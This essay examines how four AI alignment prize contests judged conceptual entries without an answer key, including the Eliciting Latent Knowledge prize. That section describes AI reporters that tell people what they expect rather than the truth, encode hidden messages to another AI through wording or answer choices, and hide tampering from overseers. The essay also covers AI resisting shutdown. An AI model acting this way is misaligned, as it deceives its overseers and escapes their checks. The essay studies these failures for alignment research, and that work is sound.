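# Judging prizes for conceptual AI alignment work when no answer key exists

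## What judges must decide when there is no answer key

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence pursue goals that agree with those of the people it affects. Much of the work concerns future systems more capable than any human, whose errors people might miss or be unable to reverse. *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2017) offered $5,000 for new ideas on the problem, and other organisers ran three more contests in 2022 and 2023. All four contests paid for written ideas, and their judges had to pick winners without ground truth, an independent fact or test that settles whether an entry is right.

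### Work that only reasoning can assess

These contests mostly sought conceptual contributions. A conceptual contribution is an argument, definition, proposed method or objection that people judge by reasoning about it, because no test they can run would settle its worth.

Elliot Nelson's entry to the AI Alignment Awards, one of the later contests, is a good example. It addresses the shutdown problem, which is how to build an AI that lets people switch it off. This is hard because a machine trained to collect rewards collects none once it is off. Nelson started from the fact that an action can be worth taking for the information it yields as well as for its immediate reward. If the people in charge use each shutdown to correct the machine's beliefs about its task and then put it back to work, a machine that is unsure of its true objective and expects the corrected version to do better has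 a reason to accept shutdown. But a machine already certain of its objective has almost no reason to accept it.

A toy simulation might show this incentive, but testing whether it would hold in a powerful system would require reading and editing that system's beliefs. Richard Ngo, the judge whose comment appears in *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*, observed that this will likely require methods for eliciting or interpreting those beliefs. He could not run such a test, but he could judge whether the reasoning held together and took the problem a step forward.

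In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. For some work, evaluators check whether a number went up. In physics, biology and mathematics, they can use experiments and proofs. Conceptual research has neither, so evaluators rely on "just thinking about it". His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where he considers humanity's record of reaching agreement much weaker.

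In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research involves many "fuzzy tasks", which lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement errs systematically. Systematic errors are worrying for a prize because adding judges tends to cancel out random errors but not shared ones. If all the judges lean the same way, a bigger panel reaches the same wrong answer with more confidence.

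But testable and conceptual work are hard to separate cleanly. In a discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research* on the online forum LessWrong, one reader objected that ordinary science also relies heavily on conceptual progress. The reader had looked up how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, found very different figures, and asked others to imagine a scientist trying to deal with them while refusing to do any conceptual work.

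Other entries can be checked only in part. Maximilian Snyder, another winner of the AI Alignment Awards, proved that no agent can meet two particular conditions at once unless its preferences are circular. A patient reader can verify the proof, but it does not show whether those two conditions are the ones that matter for switching off a real AI.

### What ground truth does for a judge

ARC Prize contestants write programs to solve abstract puzzles that untrained people can solve, and the organisers score the programs on puzzles the contestants have never seen. For the 2025 contest, ARC Prize (2025) promised a grand prize of $700,000 for reaching at least 85% on that private set within a cost limit. The best of 1,455 teams reached 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so the organisers did not award the grand prize. The fixed threshold left them no discretion. They did have discretion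 in a second competition, for papers, where they received 90 entries, thought the quality exceptional, and added five runners-up to the three top awards.

A proof serves a similar purpose in mathematics, most strictly when a computer program checks every line. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation unrelated to the ARC Prize, offered $5,000 for the answer to either of two questions about incomplete tables of numbers. One was how fast a computer can tell whether a table's blanks can be filled in to make it "positive semidefinite", a standard property of matrices. In *Prizes for matrix completion problems*, the Center said it expected a correct solution to be about as easy to verify as a paper at a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

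In the discussion below the announcement, participants settled two points without a panel because the claims could be checked. One reader challenged a proposed simplification with a matrix whose rows were (?, 1) and (1, 0). Whatever number replaces the question mark, the determinant is −1, and a positive semidefinite matrix cannot have a negative determinant. The organisers agreed and amended the problem. Another reader claimed that the first question was very likely intractable, then withdrew the claim after examining its proof more closely.

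The Alignment Research Center's current contest uses both kinds of judging. Entrants write a program that takes the internal weights of a randomly initialised neural network and estimates the network's average output. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, says the grader compares each estimate with a reference figure found by running the network on a large pool of random inputs, then multiplies the squared error by a factor for the computing power used. For the final ranking, the grader runs every program again on fresh networks that no entrant has seen. Submissions close on 17 October 2026, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

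However, $20,000 of the $100,000 on offer in this phase does not depend directly on the score. Under the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the organisers will give that sum, at their own discretion, to the method they think most improves understanding. They plan to use the score to narrow the field, starting with the highest scorers' write-ups, and then decide for themselves what is interesting in them.

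Contests with a well-defined score need policing too. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* warns that contestants could hack the tool that counts their computation. Even so, the center's researchers call it exciting that they can now make progress on some core problems by improving a score, and they describe their earlier prizes as either more pedagogical or less central to their agenda.

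### Three substitutes

Organisers without such a metric had to put something in its place. Between them, the four contests used three substitutes.

The Alignment Research Center used a counterexample test in its 2022 prize for Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), the problem of training an AI to report what it knows even where humans cannot check. Its researchers played a game between a builder, who proposes a way of training the AI, and a breaker, who describes a possible world in which the trained AI would answer wrongly despite knowing the right answer. They published the breaker's existing cases. *Prizes for ELK proposals* required a winning entrant to propose a method that the breaker could defeat only with a new case. The test measures whether an idea withstands the objections people have already thought of. Judges who rely on it can accept an idea whose fatal flaw nobody has noticed yet,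 or reject a sound idea because of a case that would never arise in practice.

The process was less mechanical than it sounds. The organisers kept the final say on every award. They also warned that they would hold ideas that only penalise an AI's outward behaviour to "a higher bar", because they suspected no such idea could work.

Expert rating is the more familiar method. The AI Alignment Awards paid for short essays on two problems: how to keep an AI from learning the wrong goal, and how to make sure it accepts shutdown. The organisers said in the discussion under *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* that, other things equal, they would prefer precise and quantifiable criteria, but that nobody had yet defined these problems sharply enough to allow them. Their early rules, which they later replaced, gave half the marks for explaining how a proposal addresses the problem, a quarter for understanding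 the problem and a quarter for admitting the proposal's limits. This kind of rating measures how good an entry looks to people who know the subject. It can be wrong when those people share a mistake, or when an entry shows a good understanding of the problem but makes no progress on it.

The second possibility has happened. John Wentworth, one of the judges, wrote that a proposal that won $11,000 "isn't particularly promising" but praised its author's understanding. As for shared mistakes, one critic of the contest associated two of its senior judges with the view that only a scientific revolution can solve alignment, and wondered how more modest proposals would fare.

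Mowshowitz and Slepnev used the simplest form of expert rating in 2017. They published no weights, said they would judge entries "subjectively", and left the final decision to Paul Christiano, the researcher who funded the prize.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, judged essays in its AI Worldviews Contest mainly by how much they changed the judges' beliefs. Open Philanthropy (2023) asked for essays on either the probability that someone develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043, or the probability of an existential catastrophe from losing control of an AGI, given that one is developed by 2070. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do nearly all economically valuable work at human cost or less. Judges gave 67% of the marks for considerations that changed their beliefs and 33% for clarifying the underlying concepts. Under this test, a mistaken essay can score well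 if it persuades the judges, and a correct one can score poorly if it tells them what they already think.

The weights make that second failure quite severe. Each criterion was scored from 0 to 10, so an essay that changed no judge's mind could earn at most 3.3 points out of 10, however clear and correct it was. An essay's score also depended on what the panellists already believed. Their estimates of the probability of AGI by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%, so an unanswerable case for 10% would shift the highest estimate but not the lowest. Open Philanthropy softened the test a little by also counting an essay as informative if it changed the shape of a panellist's uncertainty, or pointed to useful further research, without shifting the central estimate.

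### From the rules to the last word

A substitute for an answer key only specifies what to look for. Adjudication is the whole process by which organisers turn entries into awards, and it has six stages: rules, screening, scoring, payout, reasons and appeal. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023) set out most of them in unusual detail.

The rules fix the question, who may enter and what earns marks. Screening then reduces the number of entries, which can be large. The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals for ELK, and Open Philanthropy received 135 essays. At Open Philanthropy, one or two judges read each essay without the author's name to decide whether it was a good-faith entry. A good-faith entry had to have at least 500 words, contain no plagiarism or machine-written text, answer the question directly and engage somewhat with the relevant literature.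 For scoring, one to four judges chose at least 24 finalists, and one to eight judges then chose the winners. Under those rules as written, a single reader could eliminate an essay in either of the first two rounds. The panel means the people who decide the awards, not the screeners who narrow the field.

Organisers must decide how to divide the prize money. Open Philanthropy fixed six prizes in advance, two each at $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. For its ELK contest, the Alignment Research Center advertised prizes from $5,000 to $50,000 and promised $5,000 to any proposal that cleared its bar. Organisers must also decide how much to explain. The AI Alignment Awards published a judge's comment beside each winning entry. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) gives caveats about the winners as a group but no verdict on any one of them.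 Finally, organisers must decide whether to allow appeals. Under the official rules, entrants accept the sponsor's decisions as final and binding. The nearest thing to an appeal in the ELK contest came before the verdict, when entrants could email a rough outline and ask whether it was on course to qualify.

### Two ways to be wrong

A panel can reward a bad idea or miss a good one, and without an answer key, organisers cannot count either error afterwards. Missed good ideas are also harder to suspect, because winning entries attract readers and critics, while rejected ones may never be read again.

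Of the two errors, a screener can cause only misses, because the panel still judges everything the screener lets through. The harm from an undeserved award depends on how organisers divide the money. If there are exactly six prizes, giving one to a weak essay may take it from a stronger one, so judges can make both errors in a single decision. If every entry that clears the bar gets paid, an undeserved award costs the organiser money but takes nothing from the other entrants.

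What counts as a mistake also depends on what the organisers wanted. The Alignment Research Center said that a major purpose of the ELK prize was to support people who understood the problem well enough to start contributing, and the AI Alignment Awards were partly a search for new researchers. Given those aims, paying a promising newcomer for a flawed proposal may be worthwhile. Schukraft reports that Open Philanthropy's judges sometimes liked an entry because it argued clearly for a conclusion they rejected, and says that a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. On that view, rejecting a strong entry is sometimes a defensible choice, though an entrant who needed the $50,000 might disagree.

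The four contests combined these elements as follows.

| Contest | Years | Question | Who judged | Substitute for ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize | 2017–2019 | Any new idea about aligning smarter-than-human AI | Mowshowitz and Slepnev, with the final decision left to Christiano at the launch | Expert rating, no published weights |
| ELK prize | 2022 | How to train an AI to report what it knows | Alignment Research Center | Counterexample test |
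| AI Alignment Awards | 2022–2023 | How to prevent wrongly learned goals; how to keep AI open to shutdown | Four first-round judges, then Soares, Ngo and Wentworth | Expert rating against stated criteria |
| AI Worldviews Contest | 2023 | Chance of AGI by 2043; chance of catastrophe if AGI arrives by 2070 | Anonymous panel from Open Philanthropy | Belief-change test |

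## The AI Alignment Prize, 2017 to 2019: three judges and an open question

The AI Alignment Prize left more to its judges than any of the later contests did. Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev ran it without any organisation's backing and set no problem for entrants to solve. They asked for technical, philosophical or strategic writing on how to align AI smarter than humans, and excluded research on the dangers of existing systems and AI research in general. An entry could be any length, but it had to contain novel ideas and first appear online between 3 November and 31 December 2017. A reader asked whether a paper could qualify by arguing that alignment was a smaller problem than people thought, and was told that it could.

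### How the judges worked

The organisers wrote more rules for dividing the prize money than for judging entries. They would award the $5,000 to between one and five winners, with at least $2,500 for first place, $1,000 for second and $500 for any others.

Mowshowitz and Slepnev never explained in their announcements how they conferred with Christiano, who had the final say. They did not say whether all three judges read every entry, whether they scored separately before comparing views, or whether Christiano ever overruled the other two. All three signed the first set of results, but only Mowshowitz and Slepnev signed the later ones. Those mention Christiano only as the funder, so it is unclear how much judging he did after the first round. The judges gave a sentence or two of reasons for each winner in the first three rounds and none in the fourth.

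Entrants could learn more by email. The organisers offered comments on early entries so that authors could improve them before the deadline, which meant the judges helped shape some of the work they would later compare. People who submitted late missed these comments. One of them, Berick Cook, asked for feedback after the first round, and Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, wrote to him that day or soon after. Cook also asked for a list of all the entries, but Slepnev declined because he thought much of the prize's value came from drawing attention only to the winners. For the third round, the organisers warned that a large number of entries might limit their feedback. By the fourth, they had far fewer to read and said they would try to comment on every early entry.

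### Four rounds

The first round went much better than the organisers had expected. cousin_it (2018), in *Announcement*, reported over 40 entries and $15,000 in awards instead of the planned $5,000. The judges named six winners, although their rules allowed at most five. Scott Garrabrant received $5,000 and the other five received $2,000 each. Because the prize pool could grow, the judges did not have to drop one good entry to make room for another.

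They went over the announced sum again in the second round and in the fourth.

| Round | Open for entries | Entries | Prizes | Sum announced | Sum paid | Entries per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 November to 31 December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $5,000 | $15,000 | About 21 |
| 2 | 15 January to 1 April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $10,000 | $15,000 | About 15 |
| 3 | 15 April to 30 June 2018 | From 12 people | 2 | $10,000 | $10,000 | About 5 |
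| 4 | 15 July to 31 December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $10,000 | $20,000 | About 2 |

The payments total $60,000. LessWrong's user-maintained summary page, *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, has the same entry counts but gives a total of $50,000, which does not match its own figures for the four rounds.

The entry counts are also not fully comparable across rounds. In the third round the organisers counted participants, not entries, and until then one person could send in several pieces. In the second round, for instance, Johannes Treutlein listed four works and Caspar Oesterheld three. If the organisers counted such pieces separately, part of the fall from 37 to 12 comes from counting people instead of pieces. For the fourth round they asked for one entry per person, so 12 and 10 are roughly comparable. But the fourth round lasted more than twice as long as the third, so the monthly rate fell more steeply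 than the raw counts.

### What the judges praised

Garrabrant's winning post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, classifies the ways in which a measure can stop tracking the real goal once somebody optimises for the measure, a tendency known as Goodhart's law. As cousin_it acknowledged, the law was already widely known, but the judges thought that breaking it down in this new way "seems very valuable". They evidently accepted a better arrangement of a known idea as meeting the requirement for novel ideas.

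John Maxwell won $2,000 for *Friendly AI through Ontology Autogeneration*. The judges said they "aren't fans" of his overall proposal but found the accompanying philosophical ideas intriguing on their own. If their rubric had covered only whether the proposal would succeed, they might well have given him nothing.

In the second round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave first prize to a long paper by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter on how machines that learn from rewards can end up misaligned. They praised its detail and rigour and the way it tied together earlier work. Alex Zhu won the smallest prize for posts that framed several problems well and "led to a surprising amount of good discussion". In the third round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave Alexander Turner $2,500 for two posts on limiting an AI's side effects and said they were especially happy with the debate the posts had generated.

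Judges without an answer key might reasonably look at how other people responded to an entry, since a good discussion is some evidence that the idea gave readers something to work with. But this criterion also favours authors who publish early, already have an audience, or choose a subject on which many people have an opinion.

Garrabrant's second-round entry shows how little readers' approval can help judges decide which work is best. He could not choose which of four posts to submit, so he listed them in order of karma, the score that LessWrong users give a post by voting. That order was the exact reverse of how he ranked their insights. He wondered whether important ideas take more explaining, whether old ideas bored him because he had known them longer, or whether it was all noise. One reader said he had voted for three of the posts but not the fourth because its advice didn't convince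 him. Garrabrant asked the judges to pick the best post or subset. Slepnev replied that they would accept all four, so the judges never had to say whether the voters or Garrabrant had the better ranking. They awarded him $4,000 for a set of posts that they called small but noticeable steps forward.

The award to Everitt and Hutter started an argument about what the judges should reward. One reader questioned paying for a 67-page paper that was already under way if the prize was meant to bring about work that would not otherwise happen. Someone who spoke of the prize money as his own, presumably Christiano, replied that he wanted people who do good alignment work to reliably have plenty of money, and that withholding some of it from them would not serve that aim. He added that if judges paid only for work the prize had caused, every winner would have to make it look as though the prize had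 caused theirs.

The second point seems right to me<br>

because judges can compare two essays, but they cannot see what either author would have written without the prize. Asked to suggest a rule, the reader who had objected declined. He thought that prizes should have only the rules that logistics require and that the rest should stay "illegible", so that entrants could not tailor their work to it. The same secrecy leaves an honest beginner guessing at the standard.

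### Why fewer people entered

After the third round, the organisers, Mowshowitz and Slepnev, said that two and a half months might be too short, so they gave entrants five and a half months for the next round. Participation still fell slightly, so lack of writing time was probably not the main problem.

In *Announcement*, Mowshowitz and Slepnev closed the prize after the fourth round, and readers asked what had gone wrong. Slepnev answered that novelty had attracted many people to the first two rounds and then worn off. The steady decline in the figures fits this explanation, but it would fit many others too. Garrabrant's first win suggests a related cause. His post had sat in his drafts folder for months, about a fifth of it written, and he said he probably would not have finished it without the prize. If other people also had half-written ideas, the early rounds would have used up a backlog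 that took years to build. Under either explanation, the decline came from publicity and timing, and different judging would not have changed it.

Another commenter blamed discouragement, and suggested that perhaps 30 people who would not otherwise have tried alignment research made an attempt early on, then saw winning entries more polished than anything they could hope to produce. The commenter had felt this way in the second round. Someone else had stopped thinking about the prize because the winners seemed mostly to be established people who would have done the work anyway. Under the first announcement, a reader had already asked what chance he would have of contributing anything useful if professionals were entering too.

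The list of winners gives this explanation some support. Previous winners took 40% of the money in the second round and 75% in the third and fourth, counting all of a prize that Garrabrant shared with Abram Demski. Four of the ten entries in the last round won prizes, while the first round's success rate of about 15% would have produced one or two winners. If novelty had simply worn off for everyone, strong and weak entrants should have left at similar rates, so the success rate should have stayed about the same. The third round had two winners, about as many as the first round's rate predicts, so only the last round suggests that weaker entrants had left. That round's higher success rate could also have other causes, since the judges chose how many prizes to give and strong researchers had longer to write something good.

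Some evidence goes the other way. A reader who posts as SilentCal said the first list of winners made him want to take part, because he had once argued with one of them on the forum and considered that person an equal. Turner, who won in both of the last two rounds, did his first winning work in his spare time while studying and researching the design of molecules. He spent about 13 hours on the second of his two posts, including five on making it look nice. His wins show that an outsider could still win, although the time he spent on appearance somewhat supports the complaint about polish.

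Discouragement is the explanation most relevant to judging. The judges ranked beginners and full-time researchers on one scale and paid for the best work, so they could choose well every time and still drive beginners away. One commenter proposed splitting the prize into a prestigious award for the field's best work and a continuous one that would pay as soon as an entry passed a threshold, minus any salary or grant the author had already received for it.

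The size of the prize is a weaker explanation for the decline in entries. One of the organisers called it small in money and prestige and doubted that anyone would do good safety work for a chance at $5,000. That may be why participation was never large, but as a reader replied, it does not explain why participation fell. The announced minimum doubled after the first round and then stayed the same. The average payment per entry rose from about $375 in the first round to $2,000 in the last, yet entries kept falling. Falling entries could have reduced the prestige, since a contest with few entrants is less of an honour to win, but something else would have had to start the decline. Both are incentive problems that a better rubric would not have fixed.

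That leaves time, which one commenter in the closing discussion said was the main thing the prize used up. A reader asked whose time, and nobody answered, though LessWrong takes it to mean the organisers'. Reading and commenting on entries takes effort, but the judges had about a quarter as many to read in the last round as in the first. Their workload cannot explain why other people stopped entering. It may help explain why the organisers stopped, along with the reason one of them gave for suggesting it, that a project without growth is no fun to work on.

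Nobody surveyed the people who had dropped out, although a commenter in the closing discussion recommended asking applicants about their experience. Mowshowitz promised to write up his lessons from the prize and invited readers to pester him if he had not within a month. Several did, and one later looked through his posts for the write-up and could not find it.

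## The Eliciting Latent Knowledge prize: judging proposals by counterexample

The Alignment Research Center gave entrants a much narrower task than Mowshowitz and Slepnev had. It chose one problem, Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), published its own failed attempts to solve it, and listed in advance the objections that a proposal had to survive to win. The judges still had to decide which objections counted as new, which was harder than the rule implies.

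### The vault and the reporter

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond, to explain the problem. An AI controls the building's doors, traps and other machinery, often through sequences of actions too complicated for people to follow. People can see inside only through a camera.

The core of the AI is a predictor that takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, the developers train a model to imitate those judgements, and the AI searches for actions that lead to a good-looking video.

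A video can look good even when the diamond is gone. Suppose a plan ends with a thief putting a screen in front of the camera, and the screen shows the diamond on its pedestal. To predict that video, the predictor has to take the screen into account. So it "knows" about the theft, in the modest sense that its calculations depend on the theft, but the people watching the video do not.

The researchers therefore want to add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. They can train it only on cases where people are sure of the answer, but they need it to answer correctly when people would be fooled.

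Two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The direct translator converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms, so if that picture includes a thief and a screen, it answers that the diamond is gone. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. In the training cases people are right, so both reporters give the same answers. But when a screen fools people, the human simulator repeats their mistake, and the AI again favours plans that fool the camera. Mistakes in the training answers would make the human simulator score better than the direct translator, because only the human simulator would copy them.

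In these terms, solving ELK means finding a training method that produces the direct translator.

To describe failures precisely, Christiano and colleagues usually suppose that the predictor and the people each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with arrows showing which ones depend on which. The two nets may be very different. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" or "out of the country", while the predictor has one variable for every point in space. The reporter can translate easily in this case by checking each point until it finds the diamond, but translation could be enormously complicated for stranger concepts. The researchers argue only that a real AI system could reason this way about some things, and that a good training method should not fail when it does.

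### The builder and the breaker

In the game between builder and breaker, the breaker first replies to a proposal by describing a possible world. The builder says which reporter the training should produce in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the breaker's world is implausible or contradicts itself. If the argument works, the breaker has to think of another world; otherwise, the builder has to think of another method.

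The bad reporter's answer must be clearly wrong about something concrete, even though the predictor's own calculations show the truth. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake is a clear case, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years is borderline, and the researchers leave such cases aside. The breaker does not have to show that the failure is likely.

Christiano and colleagues tried several ways of making training favour the direct translator. One was to penalise complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only something like a dictionary. But the predictor could be so large, and its concepts so different from human ones, that the dictionary would be longer than the model of people.

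*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also considers penalising slow reporters. This might favour a direct translator, which can look up what the predictor has already computed, over a human simulator, which has to reason from the evidence. The penalty fails if human reasoning is quick to imitate and the predictor is so large that looking up the answer takes longer.

Another idea was to penalise reporters for relying on the late stages of the predictor's calculation, since the predicted video comes last. The breaker describes a careful thief who first rigs the camera to keep showing the diamond, then steals it only if nobody will notice. After the rigging, the predictor can calculate that people will believe the diamond is safe before it can calculate whether the theft will happen. A reporter can therefore get a lower penalty by reporting what people will believe.

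By the time of the contest, the Alignment Research Center had a list of nine features that make ELK hard. Most correspond to ways that ideas like these fail. The last three concern tampering that people do not notice, that no later experiment reveals, and that does not recognisably resemble tampering they could detect. An entry had to work in a world with all nine features, or show that some of them were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

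The researchers had two main reasons for such a strict standard. They feared a method that works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They also thought the worst case might be easier to study, because they could test many ideas on paper against simple imaginary worlds in the time it would take to build and test one.

### What earned a prize

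A proposal earned $5,000 if the Center judged that the breaker would need a new counterexample to defeat it. The Center promised $50,000 for a proposal that it had not considered and that seemed promising enough or needed a new idea to break. It offered prizes between those amounts for promising ideas it already had, for new counterexamples, and for entries that clarified the problem or were otherwise interesting.

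An entrant could therefore win money by refuting their own idea. The Alignment Research Center said entrants could describe a broad approach and then present a new counterexample showing why no version of it could work. They could also submit several proposals, but extra ones might add little to what their best one earned.

The standard could also rise during the contest. If several people submitted similar ideas, the Center could publish the idea, with credit, and a counterexample that every later entry also had to survive. It had already done something similar with four earlier proposals, rewarding them retroactively and adding the relevant objections to its list.

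This arrangement kept the Center from paying repeatedly for an idea it already knew how to refute. It also meant that the same proposal might qualify one week and fail the next. That seems reasonable if the goal is to explore the problem, since a second copy adds little, but it is a less fair measure of how well each entrant had thought.

### Two families of proposals

Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* sorts about 90% of the entries into families by the counterexamples that defeat them. In one family, entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary. Two situations can produce identical videos even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera and taken it in the other. Because the videos match, a human simulator gives the same answers for both, while a direct translator gives different ones. The developers could therefore reward a reporter for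 answers that are hard to predict, or that change when the predictor's internal state changes.

The breaker's bad reporter varies its answers at random. It uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed, a number from which a computer generates an apparently random choice, to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the video. It then answers all questions as if that world were real. Because the two situations have different internal states, they lead to different choices, and the answers vary as the reward requires. But the variation is unrelated to where the diamond is. In the training cases people are certain, so almost every world that fits the video gives the right answer and the reporter still scores well. It also doesn't have to translate anything, so it is much simpler and faster than the direct translator wherever the human simulator is.

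The Center counted the random seed as an objection already on its list, so it gave the best of these proposals only an honourable mention.

Many entrants instead proposed rewarding answers that are useful to a second AI. In the most common version, the second AI would use the reporter's answers to guess the predictor's internal state. Other entrants wanted it to predict later observations, or to attack or defend the sensors. Random answers would no longer do so well, because a second AI with limited computing power might be unable to work out the predictor's state from them, even if they contained enough information to do so in principle.

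But the reporter could send the second AI a coded message by varying its wording and sentence structure without changing the meaning of its answers. It could also encode information in its answers to questions people can't answer, since nobody could catch it answering those falsely. The answers to 20 such yes-or-no questions can carry 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million messages. If the honest answer to each is "no" nine times out of ten, independently of the others, 20 honest answers carry only about 9.4 bits on average. The dishonest reporter would then be more useful to the second AI than the direct translator.

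The Alignment Research Center believed that channels like these are essentially always available. It gave an honourable mention to proposals that they could defeat.

Some entrants tried to close the channels by removing variation in wording or by asking only questions with a few possible answers. They also required answers to different questions to be consistent, so that a reporter could not encode a message by choosing each answer separately.

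To defeat these versions, the Center had to suppose a more capable reporter, one that encodes its message in the choice of a complete, consistent world that fits the video. For example, its answer about what is happening on the far side of the moon could carry part of the message, since that has no bearing on any other answer. Entrants could block that example by avoiding irrelevant questions, but wherever tampering is plausible, people are uncertain about many relevant details too. The Center conceded that finding such a world might take too much computing power to be practical. It considered supposing that the reporter could do so a substantive further pessimistic assumption about the world, so it awarded these proposals prizes.

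### When is a counterexample new?

The judges used hidden messages to defeat both versions of the second-AI idea, but paid $1,000 for one and at least $5,000 for the other. The difference depended on how much extra they had to assume to defeat each version. They had no way to measure this, and a judge who thought it easy to hide messages in a consistent world could reasonably have given only honourable mentions.

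The Center found it harder to judge proposals that penalised reporters for using too many parts of the predictor. Entrants hoped that a direct translator could answer from a few calculations about the diamond, while a human simulator would need everything relevant to the video. In one version, the reporter chose which parts to use for each question. The breaker can answer that working out what people will believe sometimes takes fewer parts than working out what is true.

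This counterexample is very close to the careful thief, except that what people will believe becomes clear from a smaller set of calculations than the truth does, rather than earlier. The Alignment Research Center wrote that the two are "not technically the same counterexample, although they have identical structure", and that this made it somewhat ambiguous whether such proposals deserved a prize. Most of the proposals included other ingredients that took a more complex counterexample to defeat. The Center did not explain how it decided about the rest.

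The rule requires counting counterexamples but doesn't define when two of them are the same. If judges compare them in full detail, almost any change to a proposal will need a new one, because the breaker has to adapt the bad reporter to it. If they compare only the general structure, they could dismiss many proposals with the same observation, that a reporter does whatever its training rewards. The Center described this as an important and very general strategy for the breaker. The judges had to pick a level of detail between these two, and reasonable people could pick differently.

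The Center made the same kind of judgement about proposals to compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it. The compression would keep enough information to answer questions but discard what the reporter needs to guess people's beliefs in detail. The Center objected that the most efficient compression might itself work by simulating people and keeping only the information that is meaningful to them. It admitted that it was unclear whether this could be done with a reasonable amount of computation, and again it awarded prizes. In both families of proposals, larger prizes went to entries whose refutations the judges were less sure about.

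Sam Marks won with a different proposal, requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. Suppose that in a series of thefts, the thief raises the screen faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator describes the last two attempts in much the same way, but the human simulator switches abruptly from "gone" to "safe" because the video no longer shows the screen going up. The Center replied that a predictor might store its picture of the world as sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but greatly changes the meaning. The direct translator's answers would then jump suddenly too. This counterexample does not much resemble the earlier ones, so the case for a prize is easier to see.

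### The results

The Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. About 16% of entries won a prize, and the average prize was about $7,800. Nobody received the $50,000 prize, which suggests the judges found no entry that met its higher standard.

The Alignment Research Center said its decisions had involved many fuzzy judgement calls, slightly inconsistent standards between the first and second halves of the contest, and no doubt plenty of mistakes. It apologised for these but said it did not have time to correct them. One contestant publicly disputed the Center's classification of an entry. The Center also warned that the lack of a prize did not consistently reflect a proposal's value, because many entries with interesting ideas had failed to meet the condition.

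*Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the Center as just Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, and said the contest existed mostly to find researchers the Center might hire. If the two did most of the judging themselves, they had to understand nearly 200 technical proposals and look for counterexamples to them in a few months, so they must have had very little time for each.

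The payments give a rough idea of how the two halves differed. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that the judges evaluated 30 distinct proposals received before 14 January and awarded $70,000 for them. Subtracting this and the honourable mentions from the total leaves $180,000 for the other 167 proposals. The average award per proposal therefore fell from about $2,300 in the first round to about $1,100 afterwards. The Center did not say which half it had judged more leniently, and the drop could be due to stricter judging, a longer list of objections, more repetition among the entries, or stronger researchers entering early.

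The Center was surprised by how similar the proposals were. Several contained tricks, perspectives or counterexamples that were new to the judges, but at a high level most explored approaches that the Center had also considered. The problem may have only a few natural lines of attack, which independent thinkers keep finding. But a good deal of the similarity probably arose because the entrants were hardly independent. They had the same long report to read, with its suggested strategies and vocabulary, and the contest announcement named the directions the Center found promising. If so, the 197 proposals covered a much narrower range of ideas than their number suggests.

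### What survival shows

An entry that survives every known objection is useful to researchers because rejecting it requires saying something new about the problem. But a new objection can come quickly. When the Alignment Research Center announced the results, it also published a counterexample to each of the main families of winning proposals, which defeated them by its own standard.

The counterexamples could also be far-fetched. Before the contest, Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* considered detecting hidden tampering by comparing it with similar actions that lead to visible tampering. If the two start with the same steps, people might catch the AI partway through. The counterexample was an AI that first installs a device to cut its own power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. Changing any of those actions prevents the tampering,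 so there is no visible tampering to compare with. The post also suggested a more realistic case, an unpredictable environment in which a small early change affects which later actions are possible. It claimed only that such failures were possible, and put the burden on the builder to prove that they were not.

That burden excludes some ideas that could be useful. During the contest, someone proposed training the predictor itself to use concepts people can understand. Another participant answered that such a predictor might be less accurate, so developers who ignored the restriction could outcompete those who accepted it. This participant thought the idea might work in practice if the loss in accuracy was small and developers coordinated, but said the Center was not looking for that kind of solution.

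After the results came out, a reader objected to the rule in general. The reader argued that training data always fit many models, so any solution has to rely on some structure the model is known to have, which is impossible if the solution must work for all models. The reader thought the Center was excluding the most promising directions.

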